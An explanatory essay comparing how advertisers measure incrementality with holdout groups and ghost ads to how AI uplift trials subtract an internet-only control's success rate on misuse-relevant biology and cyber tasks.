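# Subtracting the base rate: marketing incrementality and AI uplift trials on misuse-relevant tasks

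## What do advertisers mean by incrementality, and what does an AI uplift trial compare?

Incrementality is the part of an outcome that an advertisement or other intervention caused, beyond what would have happened without it. Advertisers estimate it by withholding a campaign from some of the people it could have reached, then comparing how often the two groups buy. Researchers who study AI misuse make a similar comparison in an uplift trial. They give one group an AI model and internet access, give another group internet access alone, and check whether the first group does better at the same task.

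One problem for advertisers is that an ad can get credit for a purchase the customer would have made anyway. Suppose someone searches for a shop by name, clicks the shop's paid link at the top of the results and buys a pair of shoes. The ad platform records a *conversion* (any action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a site visit) and credits it to the ad. But this customer was already looking for the shop and would probably have clicked the free link just below if the ad hadn't been there.

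Marketers call this practice attribution. IAB and IAB Europe's *Demystifying Incrementality in Commerce Media* (2025), a one-page statement from two trade bodies for digital advertising, lists it first among things that are not incrementality. The list also includes before-and-after comparisons, since sales can rise during a campaign because of the season or a price cut.

The overstatement can be large. In experiments at eBay, recounted by the trade outlet PPC Land, the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that ads on searches for the company's own name brought no measurable short-term benefit. Ads on other searches lost money on average, because most of the spending went on showing ads to frequent buyers whose behaviour they did not change. But Measured, a firm that sells incrementality tests, reported in 2026 that platforms can also understate what some video ads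 add, by as much as a factor of four.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with an example in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*. If 3% of the people who see an ad go on to buy, but 2% would have bought without seeing it, the campaign caused one percentage point of the three. The 2% is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same people under the other condition, so it doesn't appear in any sales record.

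Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes. For each person, Y(1) is the outcome if that person sees the ad and Y(0) is the outcome if they don't, where 1 means a purchase and 0 means none. The ad's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the ad persuaded them to buy, −1 if it put them off, and 0 if they would have done the same either way. Each person either sees the ad or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes and can't compute the effect on an individual directly.

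The average effect over a population can be estimated. It is written E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E denotes the population average, and it equals the rate at which people would buy if all of them saw the ad, minus the rate if none did. This is an *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, stated before any data or method. An advertiser might instead choose the average effect on the people who saw the ad, which techniques such as "ghost ads" were developed to estimate. Any such average is a net figure. An average effect of 0.4 percentage points could mean that the ad persuaded 0.4% of people and put off nobody, or that it persuaded 1% and put off 0.6%.

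The obvious shortcut is to compare people who saw the ad with people who did not. It fails because advertisers aim their campaigns at likely buyers. Suppose, to extend the example, that people outside the campaign's audience buy at a rate of 0.5%. The gap between the two groups is then 2.5 points, and it splits into two parts:

(3.0 − 0.5) = (3.0 − 2.0) + (2.0 − 0.5)

The first part, one point, is the effect of the ad on the people who saw it. The other 1.5 points come from differences between the people in the two groups, who would have bought at different rates even without the ad. Chalasani and colleagues call this second part selection bias, and it can't be separated from the ad's effect in ordinary sales data.

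Random assignment removes it. If a coin toss decides who is eligible for the campaign, eligibility is unrelated to how much anyone wants shoes, so each group should contain about the same share of people who would buy regardless. A coin toss balances large groups much better than small ones. The purchase rate in the group without the ad then estimates E[Y(0)] for everybody, including the people in the other group, whose own Y(0) can't be observed. That rate is the *base rate*, the share of people who reach the outcome without the intervention, estimated from the control group. IAB's *Retail Media Measurement Guidelines* (2024) recommend randomised trials for this reason where feasible.

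### One result, two percentages

Suppose a shop randomly splits 200,000 customers into two equal groups. One is eligible for a campaign, and the other is the *holdout*, the advertisers' term for a control group excluded from the campaign. Over the following month, 2,000 people in the campaign group (2.0%) and 1,600 in the holdout (1.6%) buy something.

The campaign therefore brought in an estimated 400 extra purchases. The difference in purchase rates, 0.4 percentage points, estimates E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. With groups this large, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.52 percentage points.

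Most marketing reports give the effect as a percentage, which can be calculated in two ways. Dividing the 400 extra purchases by the holdout's 1,600 purchases gives 25%, the increase over the base rate. Dividing the same 400 by the campaign group's 2,000 purchases gives 20%, the share of that group's purchases that would not have happened without the campaign.

Both figures are called incrementality. Google's help page *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* divides the difference in conversion rates by the control group's rate and calls the result relative lift. Measured's *What is Incrementality Testing and How Do You Measure Incrementality?* divides the same difference by the test group's rate and calls the result incrementality. In Measured's example, 1.5% of the test group and 0.5% of the control group convert, so incrementality is 66.7%. Google's formula would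 give 200% for the same rates.

Amplitude's *What incrementality testing means and how it measures true marketing impact* uses two different denominators. It first describes a case in which 80% of conversions would have happened anyway and puts the incremental value at 20% of all conversions. It then gives a formula that divides by the control group, under which the same case would be a 25% lift.

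Older usage is no more consistent. *Impact of Organic Ranking on Ad Click Incrementality* (Chan and Van Alstine, 2012) reported that 89% of clicks on search ads were incremental, meaning that 89% of the ad clicks were not replaced by free clicks when advertisers paused their ads. This figure is also a share of what happened with the ads running, but the denominator is clicks on the ads rather than all visits to the site.

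Both calculations are valid, and either figure can be converted into the other. If L is the lift over the control rate and s is the share of the campaign group's purchases that the campaign caused, then s = L / (1 + L). The share can never exceed 100%, but the lift has no upper limit. In Google's illustration, a campaign responsible for 90% of conversions has a relative lift of 900%. Google also warns against comparing relative lifts across studies, because a study in which the control group hardly ever converts easily produces a high one.

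Both percentages also omit the absolute size of the effect. Amplitude's worked example, 5% against 4%, is a 25% lift, and so is the shop's 2.0% against 1.6%, but Amplitude's campaign gains ten extra buyers per thousand people while the shop's gains four. It is safest to report the two rates, so that readers can calculate the percentages themselves.

### The same comparison with an AI model

An *uplift trial* compares people given an AI model with people not given it, on the same task. In the usual version, researchers recruit volunteers, often beginners in the field, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use the model and the web, while the *internet-only control* may use the web but no AI model. Both groups get the same time limit, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them.

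To study misuse risk, researchers pick a *misuse-relevant task*, meaning one where success would help someone cause serious harm, or a safe stand-in for such a task. They measure what the model adds against a *reference condition*, which is the set of tools the control group is allowed to use.

AI uplift trials need a control group for the same reason advertisers do. A model that helps a beginner through a dangerous procedure adds little if the beginner would have got just as far with a search engine. In 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) said that human uplift evaluations compare what bad actors could do using AI with what they could do using existing tools such as internet search, in order to assess the model's "counterfactual impact". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, likewise measures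 uplift against a "status quo" such as the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes the same two groups, one with AI tools and the other with basic internet access.

The field is still small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least one group using a model and one control group. Seven dealt in some way with misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, about a thousandth of one arm of the example campaign above.

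In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five practical tasks to work on alone over 39 four-hour sessions. They assigned 77 participants to use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the ordinary web. The other 76 had the web with such models blocked. Assessors judged success without knowing which group each participant was in.

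The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Subtracting that 6.6% base rate leaves −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person, which could easily be due to chance.

Set beside each other, the two kinds of experiment line up like this:

| Part of the comparison | Advertising test | AI uplift trial |
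|---|---|---|
| What the first group gets | The ad | Access to the model, plus the internet |
| Who supplies the base rate | The holdout | The internet-only control |
| What counts as a conversion | A purchase | Success on the task |
| What the subtraction estimates | Purchases the campaign caused | Successes that access to the model caused |

Even if the parts match, the last row may not mean as much in the right-hand column as in the left. That depends a good deal on how the researchers fill in the other rows.

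*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template that requires a well-scoped claim to name the population and task, the kind of access people were assigned, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The laboratory result would read roughly as follows: among novices working alone, access to mid-2025 models on top of the web changed the rate of completing a three-task sequence by −1.4 points, compared with the web alone, over eight weeks. The shorter claim "AI gives novices no uplift in biology" omits nearly all of these details.

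### The trouble with the word "uplift"

"Uplift" is used as loosely as "incrementality", and researchers also disagree on whether to express it as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report an uplift of 18 points for novices on the easiest of three cybersecurity challenges and 5 points for technically trained participants, though they note that their estimates were generally not statistically significant. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, defines uplift as doing better than with internet-only resources and reports its headline result on biology questions as a factor of 4.16. Expressed as a ratio, the shoe campaign's uplift is 1.25.

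The term "uplift" is also used for estimates made without a control group. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimates the "researcher uplift" at Anthropic from the company's report that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that each one's total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 to account for complications such as wordier code, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate may be reasonable, but it rests on a before-and-after comparison and a model, the sort of evidence the advertising bodies exclude from their definition of incrementality.

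Marketers also use "uplift" in the term "uplift modelling", which means predicting which customers will respond most to an ad in order to target them. *Principles and Guidelines* calls this usage unrelated to the AI one. That seems too strong, since both start from the same difference between potential outcomes, which uplift modelling then breaks down by type of person.

The word "uplift" also implies a gain. Paskov and colleagues keep the term "human uplift study" because the field has settled on it, but concede in a footnote that it is a misnomer. Their counterexample is a trial by Becker and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%,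 but tasks took 19% longer with it.

That figure describes early-2025 tools and is now out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers this estimate unreliable, and probably too low a time saving, because the programmers who expected most from AI were increasingly unwilling to take part if it meant doing half their work without it.

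The objection to the name "uplift" still holds despite the newer numbers, because a trial can find that the group with AI did worse. *Principles and Guidelines* favours replacing the term with "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. "Uplift" is probably too well established to replace, and it does little harm as the name of a trial design, provided researchers report both groups' success rates and keep the minus sign on any negative result.

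## How do advertisers find out who would have bought anyway?

Advertisers count what people in the holdout buy. It is hard to match the holdout with the people who saw the ad, so advertisers have tried several designs, each new one meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. The oldest design has no randomly chosen group.

### Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not

In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that supplies audience data to advertisers, wrote in the Harvard Business Review that it was straightforward to measure an online ad's effect on sales by comparing the purchases of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. The method gave a 300% improvement among people who had seen the ads. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) replies that if this were true, ads ought to cost at least ten times what they do.

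Part of the selection bias described earlier comes from the ad system. Facebook fills each ad slot by auction, and an ad's score depends partly on how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. Users also select themselves, because people who often open Facebook tend to be more active online and so are more likely to buy things online whether or not they see an ad.

Even slight selection of this kind can have a much larger effect than the ad. In Lewis and Rao's example, an ad costs half a cent to show and each purchase brings $30 of profit, so the ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if viewers had a "10% higher" chance of buying to begin with, which they call a very modest degree of targeting, the selection effect would be 600 times the ad's effect. That factor is right only if they mean ten percentage points, which is not modest. If the base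 rate is 2% and viewers are 10% more likely to buy, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, or 12 times the break-even effect, which is still large enough to make a comparison of viewers with non-viewers useless.

Enough data about each user might correct for this. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?*, using 663 randomised experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook in the United States. They tried to estimate each campaign's effect without the control groups, by comparing users in the campaign group who had seen the ad with those who had not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's estimate of how likely that person was to respond.

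The researchers tried two methods. Matching estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, then compares viewers with non-viewers who had about the same chance. Double machine learning estimates both that chance and each user's chance of converting, and uses both to adjust the comparison. They then checked the results against those from the randomised experiments. The table gives the median lift among people who saw the ad.

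| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase or registration | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other final steps, even the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the details of many separate auctions, and platforms typically don't keep those details. The experiments all came from large campaigns on Facebook, run by advertisers who had chosen to experiment. Still, most advertisers have far less information about their customers than Facebook does, so their own adjusted comparisons are unlikely to be more accurate.

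### Comparing everyone the campaign could have reached

A holdout test avoids the selection problem by ignoring who saw the ad. The advertiser counts purchases by everyone in the campaign group, including people who never saw the ad, and by everyone in the holdout. The difference in purchase rate between the two randomised groups is the *assignment effect*, which statisticians also call the intent-to-treat effect. In the earlier example, the shoe shop's assignment effect was 0.4 percentage points.

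Many people in a campaign group never see the ad. They may stay offline during the campaign or stop scrolling too soon, or the ad may lose every auction to be shown to them. In the median Facebook experiment, 77% of the campaign group saw the ad at least once. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) reports that the share can be 3% or less if the advertiser has no list of target customers and must count everyone who was online.

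Suppose that 40% of the shoe shop's campaign group saw the ad. The other 60% could not have responded to an ad they never saw, so all 400 extra purchases came from 40,000 people. The assignment effect is therefore an average of the effect on those 40,000 and an effect of zero on everybody else:

0.4 points = (0.40 × effect on the exposed) + (0.60 × 0)

Rearranging gives the standard formula:

effect on the exposed = assignment effect ÷ share exposed = 0.4 ÷ 0.40 = 1.0 percentage point

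Suppose the 40,000 people who saw the ad made 1,200 purchases (3.0%) and the 60,000 who didn't made 800 (1.3%). Comparing those two rates would credit the ad with 1.7 percentage points. The formula gives 1.0, so the people who saw the ad would have bought at a rate of 2.0% without it. That base rate is higher than the holdout's 1.6% because the ad system chose people who were already more likely to buy. The lift is 50% for the people who saw the ad and 25% for the whole campaign group, but the number of extra purchases is 400 in both cases.

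The formula depends on assumptions besides random assignment. Being in the campaign group must affect purchases only through the ad. If the shop also emailed that group a discount code, the formula would include sales that the code produced in the ad's effect. One customer's assignment must also not affect other customers' purchases.

Finally, people in the holdout must not see the ad. Some may see it if the platform recognises browsers instead of people, because it may put someone's phone in one group and laptop in the other. Others may see it if the advertiser draws up the two groups and the platform then extends the campaign to "similar" customers, some of whom are in the holdout. If 5% of the shop's holdout saw the ad, the right divisor would be 0.35, the difference in exposure between the groups. The result would then apply only to people whose group determined whether they saw the ad.

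Which of the two effects matters depends on the decision the advertiser is making. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, argues for the assignment effect on the grounds that an advertiser's budget buys assignment, while the platform determines exposure. That seems right for deciding whether to repeat a campaign. An advertiser who wants to know whether the ad itself persuades people needs the effect on the exposed, though this effect describes only the kind of people the system selected to see the ad.

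Dividing by the share exposed does not make the estimate more precise. The shop's 95% confidence interval for the effect on the exposed runs from 0.71 to 1.29 points, which is as wide relative to the estimate as it was before. Much of that width comes from the 60,000 or so people in each group who would never see the ad. Their purchases differ between the groups only by chance, which adds noise to the estimate. When only 3% of people see the ad, the advertiser needs roughly 33 times as many people as a test that could leave out the rest, assuming purchases vary about as much among those who would see the ad as among those who wouldn't. To leave out the people who wouldn't see the ad, the advertiser has to know which members of the holdout would have seen it.

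### Showing the control group a charity ad

Advertisers can run a second campaign that shows the control group an unrelated ad, often a public-service announcement for a charity. Johnson and colleagues imagine a campaign for Christian Louboutin shoes whose control group sees ads for a sea turtle rescue. If the platform delivers both campaigns in the same way, the control users who see a turtle ad are the ones who would have seen a shoe ad. The advertiser can then exclude users who saw neither ad, along with any purchases made before a user's first ad. In one experiment that Johnson and colleagues cite, this made the estimate 31% more precise, the same improvement as a 110% larger sample would give.

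If the control group is 10% of the audience, about 10% of the advertising budget goes on turtle ads, as Chalasani and colleagues point out. Their solution was to randomise before bidding, so that the advertiser never buys a slot for anyone in the control group. This brings back the problem of unexposed people, because the advertiser loses some of its bids for the campaign group. The losses aren't random, since a rival may have bid more for the users it expected to respond best. Chalasani and colleagues call this "win bias" and correct for it with methods from drug trials in which some patients don't take the drug.

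A worse problem with charity ads is that modern platforms deliver the two ads differently. A system that learns who clicks on each ad will show the shoe ad to people who read about fashion and the turtle ad to people who read about nature. The two groups then differ in how likely they were to buy expensive shoes before seeing either ad, so the selection problem returns even though the experiment is randomised. Johnson and colleagues cite an industry figure that two thirds of spending on online display ads went through systems that optimise delivery this way by 2014.

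Google's workaround was to make the system treat the two ads as one. This made delivery equal across the groups, but the ads went to a mixture of people who liked shoes and people who liked nature, so the test no longer measured the campaign the advertiser meant to run.

### Recording an ad that nobody saw

Ghost ads provide the same information without a substitute ad. When a control user loads a page, the platform runs the real auction without the shoe ad and shows whichever ad wins. It also runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins the simulation, the platform records a "ghost" impression, meaning the user would have seen the shoe ad. The advertiser doesn't pay for the slot. The advertiser then compares people who saw the ad with control users who have a ghost impression.

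For the shoe shop, that means comparing two groups of 40,000 people, with purchase rates of 3.0% and 2.0%. The estimate is still 1.0 point, but the confidence interval narrows to 0.78–1.22. To narrow it as much with a plain holdout test, the shop would need about 80% more customers.

An ad that wins a platform's auction may not appear, because the website might reject it, for example if the bid is below a secret minimum price. Google therefore uses *predicted* ghost ads. It simulates the auction for both groups before the real one runs. It then compares the people selected by the simulation in each group and divides the difference by the share of selected people in the campaign group who actually saw the ad. In the test that Johnson and colleagues describe, this share was 99.9%. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ad, but they saw only 1.5 ads each on average, compared with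 20.2 for those it selected.

In that test, a sports and outdoor retailer was *retargeting*, which means advertising to people who had already looked at its products. Such people are especially likely to buy anyway, which made the test a hard case, but the ads still raised sales by 10.8%.

Ghost ads have a limitation when a platform adapts to each user. If someone clicks on the shoe ad, the system may show that person more shoe ads. Nobody in the control group can click on an ad that isn't there, so after the first impression the ghost record stops matching what the campaign group sees. Advertisers can still get a fair estimate by comparing everyone from the first impression onwards, but not by comparing people who saw ten ads with control users who have ten ghost impressions.

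Facebook uses a related design called ghost bids. The advertiser's ad also competes in auctions for control users, but when it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The test counts everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not it won, so it estimates the effect of being assigned to the test group. Facebook can divide that by the share of the group who saw the ad to estimate the ad's effect on them. Facebook bears the difference in price between the winning ad and the runner-up.

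### Why the samples have to be so large

Even when ad tests are well designed, most are too imprecise to detect an effect reliably. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, which can include both a heavy loss and a large profit.

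An ad can be profitable even if it raises sales only slightly, and so small an effect is hard to detect when purchases vary a great deal. Lewis and Rao's 2013 draft works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. With a 50% profit margin, a good return of 25% requires the ad to raise sales by 35 cents per person, which is 5% of the $7 average over the period. But the standard deviation of sales, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

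With N people in each group, the expected test statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (0.35 ÷ 75)

A conventional one-sided test detects an effect when t exceeds about 1.65. With a million people in each group, the expected t is 3.30, so the test will usually detect the campaign's effect. With 100,000 in each group, the expected t is 1.04, and the test will miss the effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign is quite profitable.

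Smaller differences in return are much harder to detect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad might make a bigger proportional difference.

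*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, which used predicted ghost ads by default and averaged more than 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions by 8%. Of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions, 53 found a statistically significant increase, when chance alone would have produced about five. Together, the experiments show that display ads cause some purchases, but most of the advertisers could not tell from their own test whether theirs had.

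The shoe shop's lift was large by this standard. An 8% lift among the people who saw its ad would have added 0.16 percentage points to their base rate of 2.0%. Even with ghost ads, the confidence interval would have included zero, running from −0.04 to 0.36 points.

Site visits are more common than purchases, but a lift in visits tends to overstate the lift in purchases because the extra visitors an ad brings in are less likely to buy than the usual ones. In the median Google experiment, a 10% lift in visits came with a 5.1% lift in conversions. A test that stops when the campaign ends can also count visits as extra that would have happened later anyway. For 32% of campaigns, part of the gain in visits disappeared in the weeks after the campaign ended, as one would expect if the ads had only led people to visit sooner.

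### Counting purchases wherever people make them

Advertisers must also count both groups' purchases everywhere people can buy. INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales* describes an experiment in which researchers matched a retailer's customer records with Yahoo's and found that 84% of the sales increase from online ads was offline. If the shoe shop had the same pattern but counted only online orders, it would find 64 of its 400 extra purchases and might well cancel a campaign that was working.

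Konitzer, who works at GrowthLoop, a company that runs this kind of test, describes a version of the problem that arises between websites. Someone sees a product in an ad on a social network but doesn't trust the network's own shop, so buys it from a large online marketplace. The marketplace gets the credit for the sale. If a share τ of buyers go elsewhere, and the advertiser manages to trace a share φ of those purchases back to the ad, then the fraction of the ad's sales that the advertiser can see is

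1 − τ(1 − φ)

In Konitzer's simulation, 70% of buyers purchase elsewhere and the advertiser can trace 10% of them, so it sees 37% of all purchases. The ad causes 15 purchases per 1,000 people assigned to the campaign, but crediting only the traceable ones gives an estimate of 5.5. A randomised comparison of total purchases, which Konitzer calls a *channel-complete* outcome, gives 15.4 ± 1.0. Because the simulation assumes that buyers go elsewhere, it can't show how common the problem is. The logic is sound, though, and it also applies to randomised tests. Even if a platform runs a flawless ghost-ad experiment, it will miss purchases made elsewhere if it counts only the sales it can observe.

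Incomplete counting can also make an ad look better than it is. In the eBay experiments mentioned earlier, the company stopped its search ads in a sample of cities, and most of the customers who would have clicked on them used the free links instead. If eBay had counted only the purchases that followed a click on an ad, it would have seen a large loss of sales in those cities. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) reports that counting all purchases showed the ads had a return of −63%.

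### What the control group still sees

People in the control group of an ad test still see other companies' ads, use search engines, and hear about products from friends. If the test covers only one online campaign, they may also see the same company's posters and television ads.

With ghost ads or ghost bids, the slot that the shoe ad would have filled goes to the next advertiser in line, who may be a rival shoe shop. Johnson and colleagues consider this an advantage over charity ads because it is what would happen if the company stopped advertising. Part of an ad's value may come from keeping a competitor out of the slot. A charity ad also keeps the competitor out, so a test that uses one as the control omits that part of the value and can understate what the campaign adds.

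How much a search ad adds can depend largely on what people find when it's gone, including competitors' ads. eBay's search ads added little because its free links ranked high in the results and competitors seldom advertised against its name. When other researchers ran the same kind of test for Edmunds.com, whose free links ranked lower, the site lost half of the traffic that had come through ads on its own name. Another study found that most online retailers could lose customers who searched for them by name to competitors if they didn't buy the ad themselves.

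Word of mouth is harder to deal with. Recommendations that people would have made anyway belong in the base rate. But if a customer sees the campaign and tells a friend in the holdout about it, the friend's purchase raises the measured base rate and hides part of the campaign's effect. Gordon and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in the Facebook experiments, though they note that testing for it is not generally possible. Randomising whole cities, as eBay did, should reduce the problem, since most people's friends live nearby.

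The 1.6% purchase rate in the shoe shop's holdout therefore measures ordinary buying in that month without this campaign. If a rival shop starts a sale next month, fewer people in the holdout may buy, and the same ad could bring in more or fewer extra purchases than before.

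## What does subtracting an internet-only group's success rate measure?

The shoe shop's holdout shows how many people buy without one particular campaign. The internet-only group in an uplift trial shows how many people succeed at a task without the model. Subtracting its success rate from the model group's estimates

E[Y(model and internet)] − E[Y(internet)]

where Y is 1 for a participant who succeeds and 0 for one who fails. As with ads, random assignment is what allows the control group's success rate to estimate how the model group would have done with the web alone.

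This is the same kind of quantity as the shop's 0.4 percentage points. No published source seems to make the comparison with advertising, and *Advertising Measurement* states that only marketers use the word "incrementality". The parallel therefore depends on the identical algebra and on how closely real trials resemble ad tests.

The formula means little until researchers fix the population, the task, the time limit and the model version. Even the version can be hard to fix. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as the three companies released them, adding GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore measures the effect of access to whatever those companies offered that summer, not the effect of any one model.

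### What the model can do by itself

The difference measures how much access to the model raises novices' success rate, which can be less than the model's own ability would allow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the study behind Scale Labs' factor of 4.16. The study also tested the models without novices, and they often scored higher than the novices using them. Suppose a model alone gets 60% of questions right, novices using it get 40%, and novices with only the web get 15%. The uplift is 25 points, and it doesn't include the 20 points by which the model alone outscores the novices using it.

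Some of that loss happens because novices can't tell good advice from bad. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most specialised advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice the errors.

A capable model can also add little to the success rate because the task is too easy. If 95% of a control group succeeds, no model can add more than five percentage points. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot with eight people that found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the web.

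### What the model adds depends on what is already there

Imagine a trial with four groups instead of two, with these success rates:

| | No internet | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | 5% | 20% |
| **Model** | 22% | 30% |

The model adds 10 points for people who have the internet (30 − 20) and 17 points for people who don't (22 − 5). Both figures are correct, but an ordinary uplift trial includes only the right-hand column, so it can measure only the 10-point gain.

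The two tools' effects overlap. The web alone adds 15 points and the model alone adds 17, but together they add 25, not 32. If neither tool ever makes anyone do worse, at least 7% of people would have succeeded with either one alone. Counting the web first, as an uplift trial does, credits 15 points to the web and 10 to the model. If the model is counted first, it gets 17 and the web gets 8. Tools can also reinforce each other, for instance if people use the web to check the model's answers. If the success rate with the model alone were only 8%, the model would add 3 points without the web and 10 with it.

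People sometimes confuse uplift with another comparison in the table, between the model alone and the internet alone (22 − 20 = 2 points). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual method in chemical, biological and cyber studies as comparing a model's outputs with information available from internet searches. That wording fits the two-point figure better than the ten-point one. In most trials, though, the model group also has the web, and researchers compare how well people do, not what the tools produce.

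People change how they use the web when they have a model. In the laboratory trial, the model group ran fewer web searches than the control group, although both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The model group's success rate therefore reflects the searches they skipped as well as the answers they got from the model. A model could lower someone's chances of success if its confident wrong answer replaces a video that would have helped.

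### Why researchers compare with the internet

The usual justification for this subtraction is *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what exists already. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied this argument to open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Critics had warned that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. The two sides could agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions, because only the second subtracted what people could already find online.

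Kapoor and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a misuse risk from open models should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without those models, and only then look for evidence that the models add to the risk. The person making the claim should also assess how easily defenders could respond, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They add that these six are insufficient to show an increase in risk, but not necessarily wrong.

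The method doesn't always show that a model adds little. They judged that the open models of early 2024 added little to automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools. But they found that models added considerably to the risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but models tuned to depict a particular person made them much easier to produce for people without the skill.

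GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the focus on marginal risk generally sensible. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines.

Anthropic gives a more practical reason for using the internet, arguing that researchers should compare a model with "the most easily accessible alternative", meaning whatever people would use without the model. This is the right principle for a counterfactual, but it means that once another company's chatbot is the easiest alternative, the control group should have access to that chatbot.

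### Published information and usable information

Kapoor and colleagues say that an open model merely duplicates an existing risk if it provides biological information available on Wikipedia. An uplift trial might still show that the model adds risk, because it tests whether people with a browser and a deadline manage to find the information, recognise that it is right and use it, rather than whether it is published.

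Anthropic gives two reasons why an AI model could offer more than the internet does: the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. The laboratory trial shows how hard it can be to put published information to use. It used routine techniques that biologists teach and write about. The control group could search databases, online textbooks and videos for eight weeks, but only 5 of its 76 members completed the core sequence.

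So the difference can be positive even if every relevant fact is online. A difference of zero doesn't show that the information is public either, because both groups may have failed to get it.

For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that the task was based on, which removed most of the searching. They describe the result as closer to "paper interpretation with or without LLM assistance", and expected this to shrink the possible gap between the groups. Researchers could use the same idea deliberately by adding a third group with the web and a folder of the right documents. If that group succeeded 26% of the time in the example above, finding the right documents could account for 6 of the model's 10 points. The other 4 would have to come from something else the model does, such as answering questions.

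### How much of the difference is speed

A group that works faster will be ahead when a trial ends. In the laboratory trial, the model group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than the control group. The model group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps, though it was no more likely to finish the core sequence.

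Suppose that, in the four-group example, doubling the time would have raised the control group's success rate from 20% to 27% and the model group's from 30% to 32%. The difference would have fallen from 10 percentage points to 5, and each figure would be a valid estimate for its own deadline. More time can also widen the difference, if almost no one in either group could finish by the original deadline. For misuse, the relevant deadline is the one an attacker would face, and someone working alone in secret may not have one.

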